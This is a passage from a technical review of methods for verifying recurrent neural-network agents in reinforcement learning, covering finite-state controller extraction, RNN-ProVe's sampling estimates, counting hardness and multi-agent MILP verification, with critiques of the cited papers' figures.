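The guarantee also depends on the environment's probabilities, whichever agent is deployed. If the robot's wheels slip 12% of the time instead of 10%, the two-node controller succeeds with probability 0.88 and misses the requirement.

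### Does the number of codes explode?

Marzari and colleagues object that the number of abstract states can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state or the number of steps. For instance, rounding each of 32 hidden units to one of three values would allow about 1.9 quadrillion codes. Carr and colleagues answer that only the codes the network visits become nodes. They also cap the memory.

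Koul and colleagues' results on the Atari game Pong seem to support this answer. A bottleneck of 64 numbers allows more than 10^30 codes, but the agent used only about 380 of them. Doubling the bottleneck to 128 numbers barely changed the count, and merging equivalent codes reduced it to three or four.

Pong is a weak test, however, because this version of the game is deterministic. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), Danesh, Koul and colleagues extracted a Pong machine with 383 codes in which the next code never depended on the observation. The agent played the same game every time, so the number of codes reflects the length of the game more than the agent's memory. On Lunar Lander, they found about 1,400 codes. On Acrobot, a smaller control task, widening the bottlenecks from 4 to 8 numbers raised the count from 12 to 42. They report that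 their analysis is more limited in more random environments.

The Markov chain needs a state for each combination of environment state and memory node, so its size is the product of the two counts. A continuous environment must first be divided into cells. Dividing each of Cart Pole's four variables into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells before counting memory nodes, and the result would still need a bound on the error from treating each cell as a single state.

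### Choosing the number of nodes directly

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) avoids the 3^B codes by letting the user set the number of nodes, N. Its tool, Lexpop, trains an LSTM by reinforcement learning, records about a million steps of the LSTM's behaviour and trains a second network to imitate it. The second network's memory is a choice among the N nodes, and a smooth approximation of this choice lets gradients pass through during training. After training, Lexpop runs the second network on every combination of node and observation, so the controller's table has no gaps.

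Lexpop can also use Alergia, an older algorithm. Alergia starts with a tree of all recorded histories and merges histories after which the agent behaves in statistically similar ways. It gives the user less control over the number of nodes.

The table compares the two methods with SAYNT, a solver that uses no neural network. Higher values are better. The network's values are averages over simulated runs, while a model checker computed the others. The last three rows are probabilities of success.

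| Task | States | SAYNT | Network | Alergia | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The controllers from the second network have only three nodes but perform nearly as well as the original network. They clearly beat SAYNT on the three largest tasks but do worse on rocks-16. Hudák and colleagues could not run Carr and colleagues' method, so they could not compare the two methods directly.

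Lexpop can also search for one controller that works across a whole family of environments. It finds the environment in which the current controller does worst, adds it to the training set and repeats. On a drone task with 3,200 variants, Lexpop's average guaranteed probability of success was 0.59, compared with 0.01 for the earlier method RFPG.

Small controllers fit less well here, because the memory has to track both the hidden state of the environment and which environment the agent is in. On an obstacle-avoidance task with 7,056 variants, the controller was limited to ten nodes, and the gap between it and the network widened as the network improved. When the researchers gave the second network a continuous memory instead of a choice among nodes, it matched the original. They conclude that the loss came from the limit on memory, not from the training.

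## What can sampling establish when exact checking is too slow?

Exact checks of the lander took minutes at ten steps, and the exact methods don't cover GRUs or LSTMs. A sampling method only has to run the network, so it works with any kind of recurrent unit. But it gives an estimate with a margin of error instead of a proof.

RNN-ProVe, a tool released in May 2026, samples the agent's hidden states to estimate what share of the feasible ones lead to a bad action. A hidden state is feasible if some real history of interaction can produce it. The user specifies which actions are bad and fixes a state of the environment, along with the observation the agent receives there, so that the agent's choice depends only on its hidden state.

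In the example of the agent that pushes s past zero, s is 0 only at step 2, when the memory equals s_0. The feasible memories at s = 0 therefore run from 1 to 2, although the network's memory could lie anywhere between 0 and 4 if the observations were arbitrary numbers up to 2. Suppose a push above 0.8 is bad because it takes the state below −0.4. The agent's push is half its memory, so memories above 1.6 lead to a bad push.

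| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bad memories among all memories | 2.4 out of 4 | 60% |
| Bad memories among feasible ones | 0.4 out of 1 | 40% |
| Bad and feasible memories among all memories | 0.4 out of 4 | 10% |

RNN-ProVe is meant to estimate the 40%. The 60% is too high because it includes memories between 2 and 4, which the agent never has when s = 0.

### Why exact counting is hard

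Deciding whether a ReLU network has any bad input is NP-complete. Counting the bad inputs is in #P, the class of problems that count the solutions to an NP problem. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, prove that counting is #P-hard for feed-forward networks by translating logical formulas into networks. Take the formula

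(A or B or not C) and (not A or B or C).

With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

y_1 = 1 − ReLU(C − A − B), y_2 = 1 − ReLU(A − B − C).

Each y is 1 if its half of the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The sum is 2 exactly when the whole formula is true, which happens for six of the eight combinations of A, B and C. If 2 is the unsafe output, counting the unsafe inputs means counting the combinations that satisfy the formula, which is #P-hard.

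The result carries over to recurrent agents because, with the observation fixed, one step of the agent is a feed-forward network whose input is the hidden state. The translation assumes that every input is 0 or 1, but a hidden state can contain any number in between, and A = B = C = 0.5 also gives an output of 2. An extra layer solves this by pushing almost every number below 0.5 to 0 and almost every number above it to 1. The unsafe share of the hidden space is then almost exactly the share of combinations that satisfy the formula.

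Marzari, Corsi and their co-authors also built an exact counter. It keeps halving the input region until a verifier proves that each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units, the counter took between three and four hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. For a recurrent agent with 32 hidden units, it would have to handle 32 inputs.

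### How RNN-ProVe filters hidden states

RNN-ProVe works in four steps:

1. While the agent trains, record each state of the environment it visits together with its hidden state at that moment.
2. Use these pairs to train a classifier that predicts whether a given hidden state is feasible in a given state of the environment. In the experiments, this was a small network with two layers of 64 units.
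3. For the state to be checked, draw random vectors from the hidden space and discard those the classifier rejects.
4. Run the agent for one step from each remaining vector and compute the share of bad actions.

The method uses the recorded pairs instead of equations for the environment. An agent in training tries many poor actions as well as good ones, so the pairs cover histories that the trained agent would seldom produce. But like finite-state extraction, the method can miss histories that did not occur during recording.

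Training also changes the network's weights, so the finished agent may be unable to reach a hidden state recorded early in training, even after the same history. A user could avoid this by replaying the recorded histories with the final weights.

### How many samples are enough?

The sample size comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If p is the true share of bad cases and p̂ the share among n independent samples, then

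P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough to take

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

RNN-ProVe uses the formula twice, once for the classifier's error rate on held-out examples and once for the share of bad actions. Suppose the user wants a total error of at most 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, and the classifier is wrong on 1% of the held-out examples. That leaves 4 points, or ε = 0.02 for each estimate. The allowed failure probability of 0.001 is also split in two, so δ = 0.0005. Each estimate then needs

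ln(4,000) / 0.0008 = 8.294 / 0.0008 ≈ 10,368 samples.

The formula gives 10,368 hidden states, which the developers misprint as 10,362. They estimate the total work at about twice this number, but the formula counts only hidden states that the classifier accepts. In their smallest test, the classifier accepted 12.7% of the candidates, so 10,368 accepted hidden states would require about 81,000 candidates.

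The method scales well because the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the size of the network. However, halving the error quadruples that number. Estimating the violation rate to within 0.05 percentage points, which might be necessary if the true rate were 0.1%, would take about 16.6 million accepted hidden states. The developers acknowledge that very rare violations require large samples.

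In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) advise against using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate probabilities because it needs too many samples. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and is just as sound. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 samples, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality.

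The difference is much larger for rare events. If none of the 10,368 samples above were bad, Hoeffding's inequality would show only that the true share is below 2%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval would put it below 0.08% at the same confidence level.

### The grid and box-pushing experiments

The developers tested RNN-ProVe on two tasks. In the navigation task, an agent crosses a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells, and the agent observes only the cells next to it. An action is bad if it leads to a collision. In the other task, two agents must push a large box to a goal. Each sees only the cell in front of it, and the box moves only if both push at once. When both are in position, any action other than pushing is bad.

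All the agents use GRUs, and the developers checked ten separately trained policies for each task. On the navigation task, they compared RNN-ProVe with two alternatives. One is an exact baseline that adapts the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues and uses the same classifier as RNN-ProVe to identify feasible hidden states. The other samples hidden states without a filter. The table gives average violation rates for one million candidates, with RNN-ProVe's stated error at 99% confidence.

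| Task | GRU units | Exact baseline | No filter | RNN-ProVe | Stated error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43%, 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42%, 0.03 s | 1.00 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01%, 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37%, 0.02 s | 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | Over 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79%, 0.02 s | 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | – | 1.18%, 0.02 s | 1.76 |
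| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | – | 1.73%, 0.05 s | 2.12 |

On the 4 × 4 grid, sampling without the filter gives a violation rate about 17 times as high, mostly because it includes hidden states that the agent would never have in those positions.

RNN-ProVe's times of a few hundredths of a second must exclude preparation, because training a classifier for 1,000 passes over the data takes longer than that. Once the classifier is trained, checking another state takes almost no time. The exact baseline took more than 17 minutes on the 8 × 8 grid and reached its 45-minute limit on the 16 × 16 grid.

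In the last three rows, the stated error is larger than the estimated violation rate. On the 16 × 16 grid, the result is consistent with any violation rate from 0% to 3.4%. The classifier's measured error on that grid is 1.64%, twice the estimated violation rate.

In the box-pushing task, the number of accepted hidden states also grows more slowly than expected. On the smaller grid, the classifier accepted 20,320 hidden states from 100,000 candidates but only 41,061 from a million, although ten times as many candidates should yield about ten times as many accepted states. The larger grid shows the same pattern, while the numbers in the navigation task do rise tenfold. The box-pushing runs may have drawn their candidates differently or removed duplicates. In either case, it is unclear whether Hoeffding's inequality still applies, because it requires independent samples.

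### What is the percentage a percentage of?

The theorem behind RNN-ProVe concerns the share of the whole hidden space taken up by bad feasible states, which is the 10% in the running example. But the tool divides the number of bad samples by the number of accepted samples, which estimates the 40%. The two shares are equal only if every hidden state is feasible.

On the 4 × 4 grid, the classifier accepted 127,359 of a million candidates. About 1,800 led to a bad action, which is 1.42% of the accepted candidates and 0.18% of all candidates. The reported figure is the first percentage, and the quantity in the theorem is the second. They differ by 1.24 percentage points, more than the stated error of 1.00. On the 8 × 8 grid, 13.37% of the accepted hidden states led to a bad action, or about 1.5% of the whole space. That is a difference of almost 12 points, against a stated error of 1.05.

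The share of feasible hidden states is the more useful quantity, so it makes sense to correct the theorem and keep the tool's calculation. Hoeffding's inequality covers the sampling error in this share too, but the classifier's mistakes affect it more. Suppose the classifier accepts 12.7% of the hidden space, including 1% of the whole space that it should have rejected. Then nearly 8% of the accepted hidden states are infeasible, and the estimate could be off by about 8 percentage points, while the theorem allows for only 1.

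The developers measure the classifier's error on held-out examples from the recorded data, but the candidates come from all over the hidden space. High accuracy on the recorded data therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy on the candidates. In the extreme case where every held-out example is feasible, a classifier that accepted everything would score perfectly and filter out nothing. The measured error is also an average over many environment states, so the classifier could be much less accurate in the one state the user wants to check, especially if the agent rarely visited it.

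One experiment tests the classifier directly, on a 4 × 4 grid where the developers could determine exactly which hidden states are feasible. The exact baseline gave 1.44% with this information and 1.43% with the classifier, so the classifier's mistakes barely changed the result. On the 8 × 8 grid, both RNN-ProVe and the baseline relied on the classifier. Their agreement is evidence that the sampling works, but errors in the classifier would make both results wrong.

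Even measuring the feasible hidden states by volume is doubtful in these environments. A grid offers finitely many observations, so an agent that starts with a fixed memory can reach only finitely many hidden states in a given number of steps. A finite set of points has zero volume, so a random vector would almost never match one exactly. Unless the hidden space is divided into cells, the accepted 12.7% must consist almost entirely of vectors that are only near feasible hidden states. Such a vector will often lead to the same action as the feasible state near it, but the theorem doesn't account for cases where the actions differ.

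### From a share of hidden states to a risk of failure

Even a perfect estimate of the share can differ from the probability that the agent fails in use, because RNN-ProVe gives every part of the feasible region equal weight, while real runs visit some parts far more often than others. In the running example, 40% of the feasible memories lead to a bad push. The agent makes that push in only 10% of runs if nine out of ten runs start with s_0 below 1.6, but in 90% if nine out of ten start above 1.6.

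The developers describe their figure more cautiously, as the likelihood of a bad action when the agent reaches a state from "arbitrary feasible histories". They use it as a sign of how well the agent copes with unusual histories, which is reasonable.

To estimate the risk in use, one can instead sample whole runs, a method called statistical model checking. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) applies it to networks that steer a vehicle around a slippery track, where each attempt to change speed or direction fails with a probability of 20%. The researchers simulate runs to estimate the probability that the vehicle crashes or reaches the goal, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. They repeat this from different starting points to map where the network is unsafe.

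Their networks are feed-forward, but the method would also work with a recurrent agent that kept its hidden state during each run. Every hidden state reached would then be feasible, so no classifier would be needed. The method needs a probability for everything that can happen in the environment, so it can't handle non-deterministic environments. RNN-ProVe doesn't require the user to supply these probabilities, but its recorded data still depend on how the environment behaved during training.

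Rare failures are a problem here too. As Gros and colleagues note, the number of runs needed for a confident answer may explode.

The choice of distribution also mattered in earlier work. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) tested recurrent classifiers on random sequences of symbols, with a sample size based on Hoeffding's inequality. By default, every symbol was equally likely at each position, so the guarantee covered sequences drawn that way, not the ones a user might supply. Their printed formula swaps the error and the failure probability, so for an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05, it gives 1,060 sequences instead of the 18,445 that the inequality requires. They found random testing slower at exposing mistakes than their own method, which learns a finite automaton from the network and uses it to choose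 what to test.

For a team, RNN-ProVe checks each agent separately and reports the worst agent's failure rate. In box pushing, this rate is only a lower limit on the team's risk, because one agent's mistake is enough to stop the box. If two agents each fail in 1.73% of cases, at least one of them fails in 1.73% of cases if they always fail together, and in 3.46% if they never do. Whether separate checks can be enough depends on how the agents interact.

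### Is a rate more useful than a verdict?

An exact verifier returns "unsafe" whether an agent fails in one feasible hidden state or in half of them. Marzari, Corsi and their co-authors argue that counting the failures would let developers choose the safest of several networks, reduce violations during training and estimate the probability of error. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues add that knowing where an agent fails helps developers decide what more data to collect and when a backup controller should take over.

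The navigation agents on the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids all have good training scores, but the violation rate is about 1% on one grid and 13% on the other. A map of the 8 × 8 grid shows that the violations are concentrated in particular cells near obstacles, so a developer can investigate those cells first.

The evidence for ranking networks is weaker. In 2023, Marzari, Corsi and their co-authors applied an approximate counter, CountingProVe, to 34 aircraft collision-avoidance networks that violate the same requirement. After about four hours per network, it returned an interval for each network's violation rate, with 99% confidence. All 34 intervals include the range from 2.35% to 2.50%, so they don't establish that any network is safer than another. Narrower intervals might separate them, but would take longer to compute.

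A rate also can't replace a proof when a single failure is unacceptable, because RNN-ProVe can miss bad actions in hidden states that it didn't sample or that the classifier wrongly rejected. Its developers say that direct enumeration may be better when an agent has few feasible histories or violations are extremely rare. So far, the method handles only environments with discrete states, actions and observations. For a pendulum or a lander, a user would first have to divide the continuous quantities into cells or find another way to describe which hidden states are feasible.

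When RNN-ProVe finds a bad action, it returns only a hidden state, whereas an MILP solver returns a complete run. A developer still has to find a history that produces that hidden state, or a state close enough to it to trigger the same action. Searching the recorded training runs is the obvious first step.

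## What changes when several recurrent agents act together?

The 2019 study by Akintunde and colleagues covers "closed-loop systems of one agent", and its model allows only one network. In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues introduced the first method for several agents with memory.

### A team as one agent with a divided memory

In the 2025 model, n agents share one environment. Agent i has its own observation function o_i, its own network r_i and its own hidden state h_i. At each step, every agent computes its action and its next memory from the state s:

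(a_i, h_i') = r_i(o_i(s), h_i).

All the actions take effect at once, and the environment moves to one of the states it allows:

s' ∈ τ(s, a_1, …, a_n).

No agent can read another's memory, so the agents influence each other only through the environment. The complete state, (s, h_1, …, h_n), includes every agent's memory, and each memory may start at any value in a given set. A team may mix recurrent and feed-forward agents.

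The single-agent encodings extend to this model because a team is equivalent to one agent with a larger memory. For two agents with recurrent weights W_1 and W_2, the combined network stacks the two hidden states and uses the matrix

[W_1 0; 0 W_2],

where the zeros keep the memories apart. In the recursive MILP, each step's block of constraints then contains n networks instead of one.

The number of ReLUs grows in proportion to the number of agents. With 16 hidden units per agent, ten steps need 160 ReLUs for one agent and 640 for four, so the worst case rises from 2^160 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to 2^640. Extra agents don't multiply the number of runs, however. Four agents with five actions each have 625 possible joint actions, but their trained networks produce only one of them in any given complete state.

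Bound propagation has a further problem with teams, because it bounds each agent's action separately and doesn't track how the actions are related. Suppose two robots carry a table, and its tilt changes by a_1 − a_2 at each step. If both robots run the same network on the same observations from the same starting memory, their actions are always equal and the table stays level. But if the method records only that each action lies between 0 and 1, the computed range of the tilt widens by 1 in each direction at every step. The MILP preserves the relation between the actions and finds a tilt of zero.

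Finite-state controllers would also become expensive for a team, since four controllers with ten memory nodes each have 10,000 combinations of nodes.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

It would be much cheaper to verify each agent separately, but safety does not carry over from the agents to the team. Let the environment follow

s' = s − 0.6 (a_1 + … + a_n),

where each agent plays ReLU(s) and s must never fall below zero.

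| Agents | Next state from s ≥ 0 | Run from s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 s | 1, 0.4, 0.16, … |
| 2 | −0.2 s | 1, −0.2, −0.2, … |
| 3 | −0.8 s | 1, −0.8, −0.8, … |

One agent alone never takes s below zero, but two agents together do so in a single step, even though each makes the same push it would make alone.

A proof for one team size doesn't cover the next size up either. With 0.3 in place of 0.6, three agents are safe because s' = 0.1 s, but adding a fourth is unsafe because it makes s' = −0.2 s. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) treat the number of agents as a parameter to verify systems of arbitrarily many agents. Their neural-symbolic agents combine neural networks with programmed logic.

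Failures don't carry over either. One of the two robots would tip the table if it lifted alone, but together they keep it level.

Memory adds a less obvious kind of failure, because a partner can change what an agent remembers. When the recurrent agent that pushes s past zero starts at s = 2 and acts alone, s never falls below −0.5. If a partner raises s by 1, 1.5 and 1.75 in the first three steps and then stops, it exactly cancels the agent's pushes in those steps, so s stays at 2 while the agent's memory climbs to 3.5. After that, s falls to 0.125, then to −0.875, and settles at −0.9375. Each agent alone meets the requirement s ≥ −0.5, since the partner only ever raises s, but together they violate it after the partner has stopped.

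### When are separate checks enough?

Checking each agent separately is enough if the agents can't affect each other's observations or each other's part of the state. In most teams they can, so the verifier must make some assumption about the other agents.

The most cautious way to verify one agent is to assume that the others might take any action at any step. The verifier replaces their networks with a free choice of action, which makes them part of the non-deterministic environment. If every agent passes such a check, the team is safe, and each agent's proof remains valid even if someone retrains its partners. Each check is also smaller than a joint check of all the agents. For four agents with 16 units each and nine steps, it contains 144 ReLUs instead of 576, plus a few binary variables for the partners' choices.

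The 2021 model by Akintunde and colleagues could represent such partners for an agent without memory, if each partner has finitely many actions. Three partners with five actions each would give up to 125 possible next states per step. The recursive MILP does not have to list the next states, because it searches for a single bad run and can treat each partner's action as another unknown.

This caution makes many true properties unprovable. If the factor in the example is 0.4, two agents are safe together, because s' = 0.2 s. But suppose the verifier assumes the second agent can play anything from 0 to 2. From s = 1, the first agent plays 1, the second might play 2, and s would fall to 1 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.2. The problem is severe for collision avoidance, since no robot can be guaranteed to avoid another that might chase it into a corner.

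The proof can succeed under the narrower assumption that the partner's action never exceeds s while s ≥ 0. Then s' is at least s − 0.4 s − 0.4 s = 0.2 s, which is safe. A separate check confirms that each network stays within the limit, as ReLU(s) does. Each agent's safety depends on the other agent staying within its limit, but the argument is not circular because the limits at one step keep s ≥ 0, which is all that the limits at the next step require.

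Such limits are harder to find for recurrent agents. The agent in the running example plays ReLU(0.5h + s), which for s ≥ 0 is greater than s whenever its memory h is positive. A usable limit would have to depend on h, much as the pentagon-shaped invariant did for one agent.

Another approach is to define team safety so that it splits into separate checks. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues count a cooperative team as failing if at least one agent has a feasible hidden state that leads to a bad action. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the RNN-ProVe paper, checks its box-pushing team agent by agent this way. The definition suits tasks where one can recognise a bad action without looking at the other agents. It can't express the overshoot in the example, where each push is harmless without the other. The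 feasible hidden states must also come from runs of the whole team, since a partner can lead an agent into hidden states it would never reach alone. Marzari and colleagues leave open when agent-by-agent checks guarantee that a team is safe, and how verification should handle coordination that exists only in the agents' hidden states.

### The Simple Spread experiment

Hosseini and colleagues verified all the networks together, using teams of two and four agents in Simple Spread, a simulation in which n agents have to cover n landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, which is 4n numbers, and can move in four directions or do nothing. Each agent's network has two recurrent layers of 8 units. The agents may start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2.

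Both properties in the experiment concern only the first agent. One is that it reaches a landmark and stays there, and the other is that it keeps returning to one. The agent counts as being at a landmark if its horizontal and vertical distances from it add up to at most 0.1. Neither property covers collisions or the other agents' landmarks, so the experiment shows that the method can handle several networks at once but doesn't test whether the team completes its task.

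Each property has a parameter t, from 0 to 9. The paper defines each temporal operator over up to t steps ahead, and the properties nest one operator inside another, so they reach as far as step 2t. At t = 9, the solver must cover 18 steps, with 576 ReLUs in the hidden layers for two agents and 1,152 for four. Every case needed the MILP solver, and the solving time grew almost exponentially with t.

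### Did the researchers exchange two labels?

The reported verdicts can't be right for the formulas as printed. With P for "the first agent is at a landmark", the paper defines

ξ_t = always (within t) eventually (within t) P,

χ_t = eventually (within t) always (within t) P,

and reports that χ_t holds while ξ_t fails. In other words, the agent always reaches a landmark and stays there, yet it doesn't keep returning to one.

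When t = 3, the formulas concern three time windows: steps 2 to 4, 3 to 5 and 4 to 6. χ_3 means that the agent is at a landmark throughout at least one window, and ξ_3 means that it is at a landmark at least once in every window. Step 4 belongs to all three windows, so an agent that stays at a landmark throughout one of them has visited a landmark in all of them. The same argument works for every t ≥ 1, with step t + 1 as the shared step, so χ_t implies ξ_t.

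The most likely explanation is that the researchers swapped the two labels. Their text introduces staying first and returning second, while the formulas appear in the opposite order. If the labels were swapped, the first agent keeps returning to a landmark but isn't guaranteed to stay at one. The conference proceedings and the longer online version give the same formulas and verdicts. The figure doesn't show whether the labels were swapped, because its legend identifies the curves only as ξ and χ.

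An exchange wouldn't explain everything, because at t = 1 the only window is step 2, so the two formulas mean the same thing and can't have different verdicts. It is also doubtful that either holds there. In the two-agent version, an agent that starts in the corner at (1, 1) is 1.5 units from the nearest landmark and would have to cover 1.4 units in two steps. The reported verdicts may apply only to larger values of t, or the code may count steps differently.

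### What can a coalition enforce?

Linear temporal logic describes what a team does in every run, while alternating-time temporal logic describes what a group of agents, called a coalition, could bring about by choosing its actions well. Suppose two people meet in a corridor, and each can step to the north or south side. They pass if they pick different sides.

| Statement | True? |
|---|---|
| The first person can make sure that they pass | No |
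| The second person can't prevent them from passing | Yes |
| Together, they can make sure that they pass | Yes |

The first two statements differ in who has to choose first. The first person can reply successfully to whichever side the second person picks, but has no single choice that works against both sides.

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) checks such statements for a fixed number of steps. Its agents perceive the environment through a feed-forward network, and programmed rules determine which actions each agent may choose. This choice matters because an agent whose trained network always picks a single action can enforce only what it already does.

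The MILP encodes "the coalition can reach P at the next step" with a binary variable for each joint action of the coalition and a separate next state for each possible response by the other agents and the environment. With b options for each of K agents and the environment, one step can have b^(K+1) outcomes, so the MILP can grow exponentially with both the number of agents and the number of steps. The known complexity bounds are the same as for bounded CTL.

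The researchers tested the method on two aircraft on a near-collision course. Each aircraft has an advisory system of nine networks, one for each advisory it might have given a second earlier, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units. When an aircraft's climb rate doesn't comply with the advisory, its pilot chooses between two accelerations. The property checked is that one pilot can ensure the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in altitude after k seconds. The table gives the solving times in seconds for four starting differences in altitude, with a one-hour limit.

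| k | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Over the limit | Over the limit | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | Over the limit | Over the limit | 9.63 | 9.22 |

These times are for a single large MILP. Splitting the problem into many smaller ones reduced the solving time for the three-second case at −30 feet to between 59 and 104 seconds, but the case at 10 feet then timed out.

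A positive answer may also depend on information that the coalition lacks. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors, and the agent has no way of knowing which. Under the paper's definition, the agent can still win from both starting states, because its strategy may open a different door in each, even though the two states look the same to it.

The strategies are memoryless, so an agent's choice depends only on its current local state. That state includes the perception network's latest output, and the network may take its own previous output as input. Formally, this is a recurrent update with the previous output as the hidden state. Akintunde and colleagues don't use it that way, and in their experiment the only output carried forward is one of nine advisories.

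### Games with probabilities

Stochastic games assign probabilities to the environment's next states and payoffs to outcomes. Research on them usually aims to compute good strategies rather than check trained ones. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) covers two agents with directly opposed goals. Each agent has finitely many local states and perceives a continuous environment through a neural classifier.

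Agents often have goals that differ without being opposed. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) study such agents in games with a fixed number of steps. They compute Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone, and correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the agents. They show that solving the last step first and working backwards, which is the obvious method, can return arbitrarily bad equilibria. Their algorithm improves an approximate solution by solving a series of nonlinear programs.

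Memory matters when an agent sees only part of the state. Yan, Santos and colleagues study games between one partly informed agent and one fully informed agent in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), with examples of a vehicle meeting a pedestrian and a pursuer chasing an evader. The partly informed agent's memory is a belief about the environment's state, which an algorithm computes from the model, so no recurrent network is involved. In the version in *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2024), a ReLU classifier maps each environment state to one of finitely many percepts, and the agent's local states are also discrete.

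The table shows which of these questions researchers have answered for agents with recurrent memory.

| Question about the group | Done for recurrent agents? |
|---|---|
| Does every run satisfy a bounded property? | Yes, for teams of two and four |
| Does every run satisfy an unbounded property? | The method covers teams, but the experiments have one agent |
| How often does some agent take a bad action? | Yes, as an estimate from samples |
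| Can a coalition enforce an outcome within k steps? | No |
| What are the optimal or equilibrium strategies? | No |

In the longer version of their paper, Hosseini and colleagues name alternating-time logic as a possible extension. Memory would make this computationally demanding, because each branch leads to different observations and therefore different hidden states. Suppose there are two agents, each with two options and a perception network of 16 recurrent units. To refute the claim that the first agent can enforce an outcome in five steps, the solver has to follow every sequence of that agent's choices, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points instead of 5. Copying both networks at each point would give the MILP 992 ReLUs, compared with 160 for a single run.
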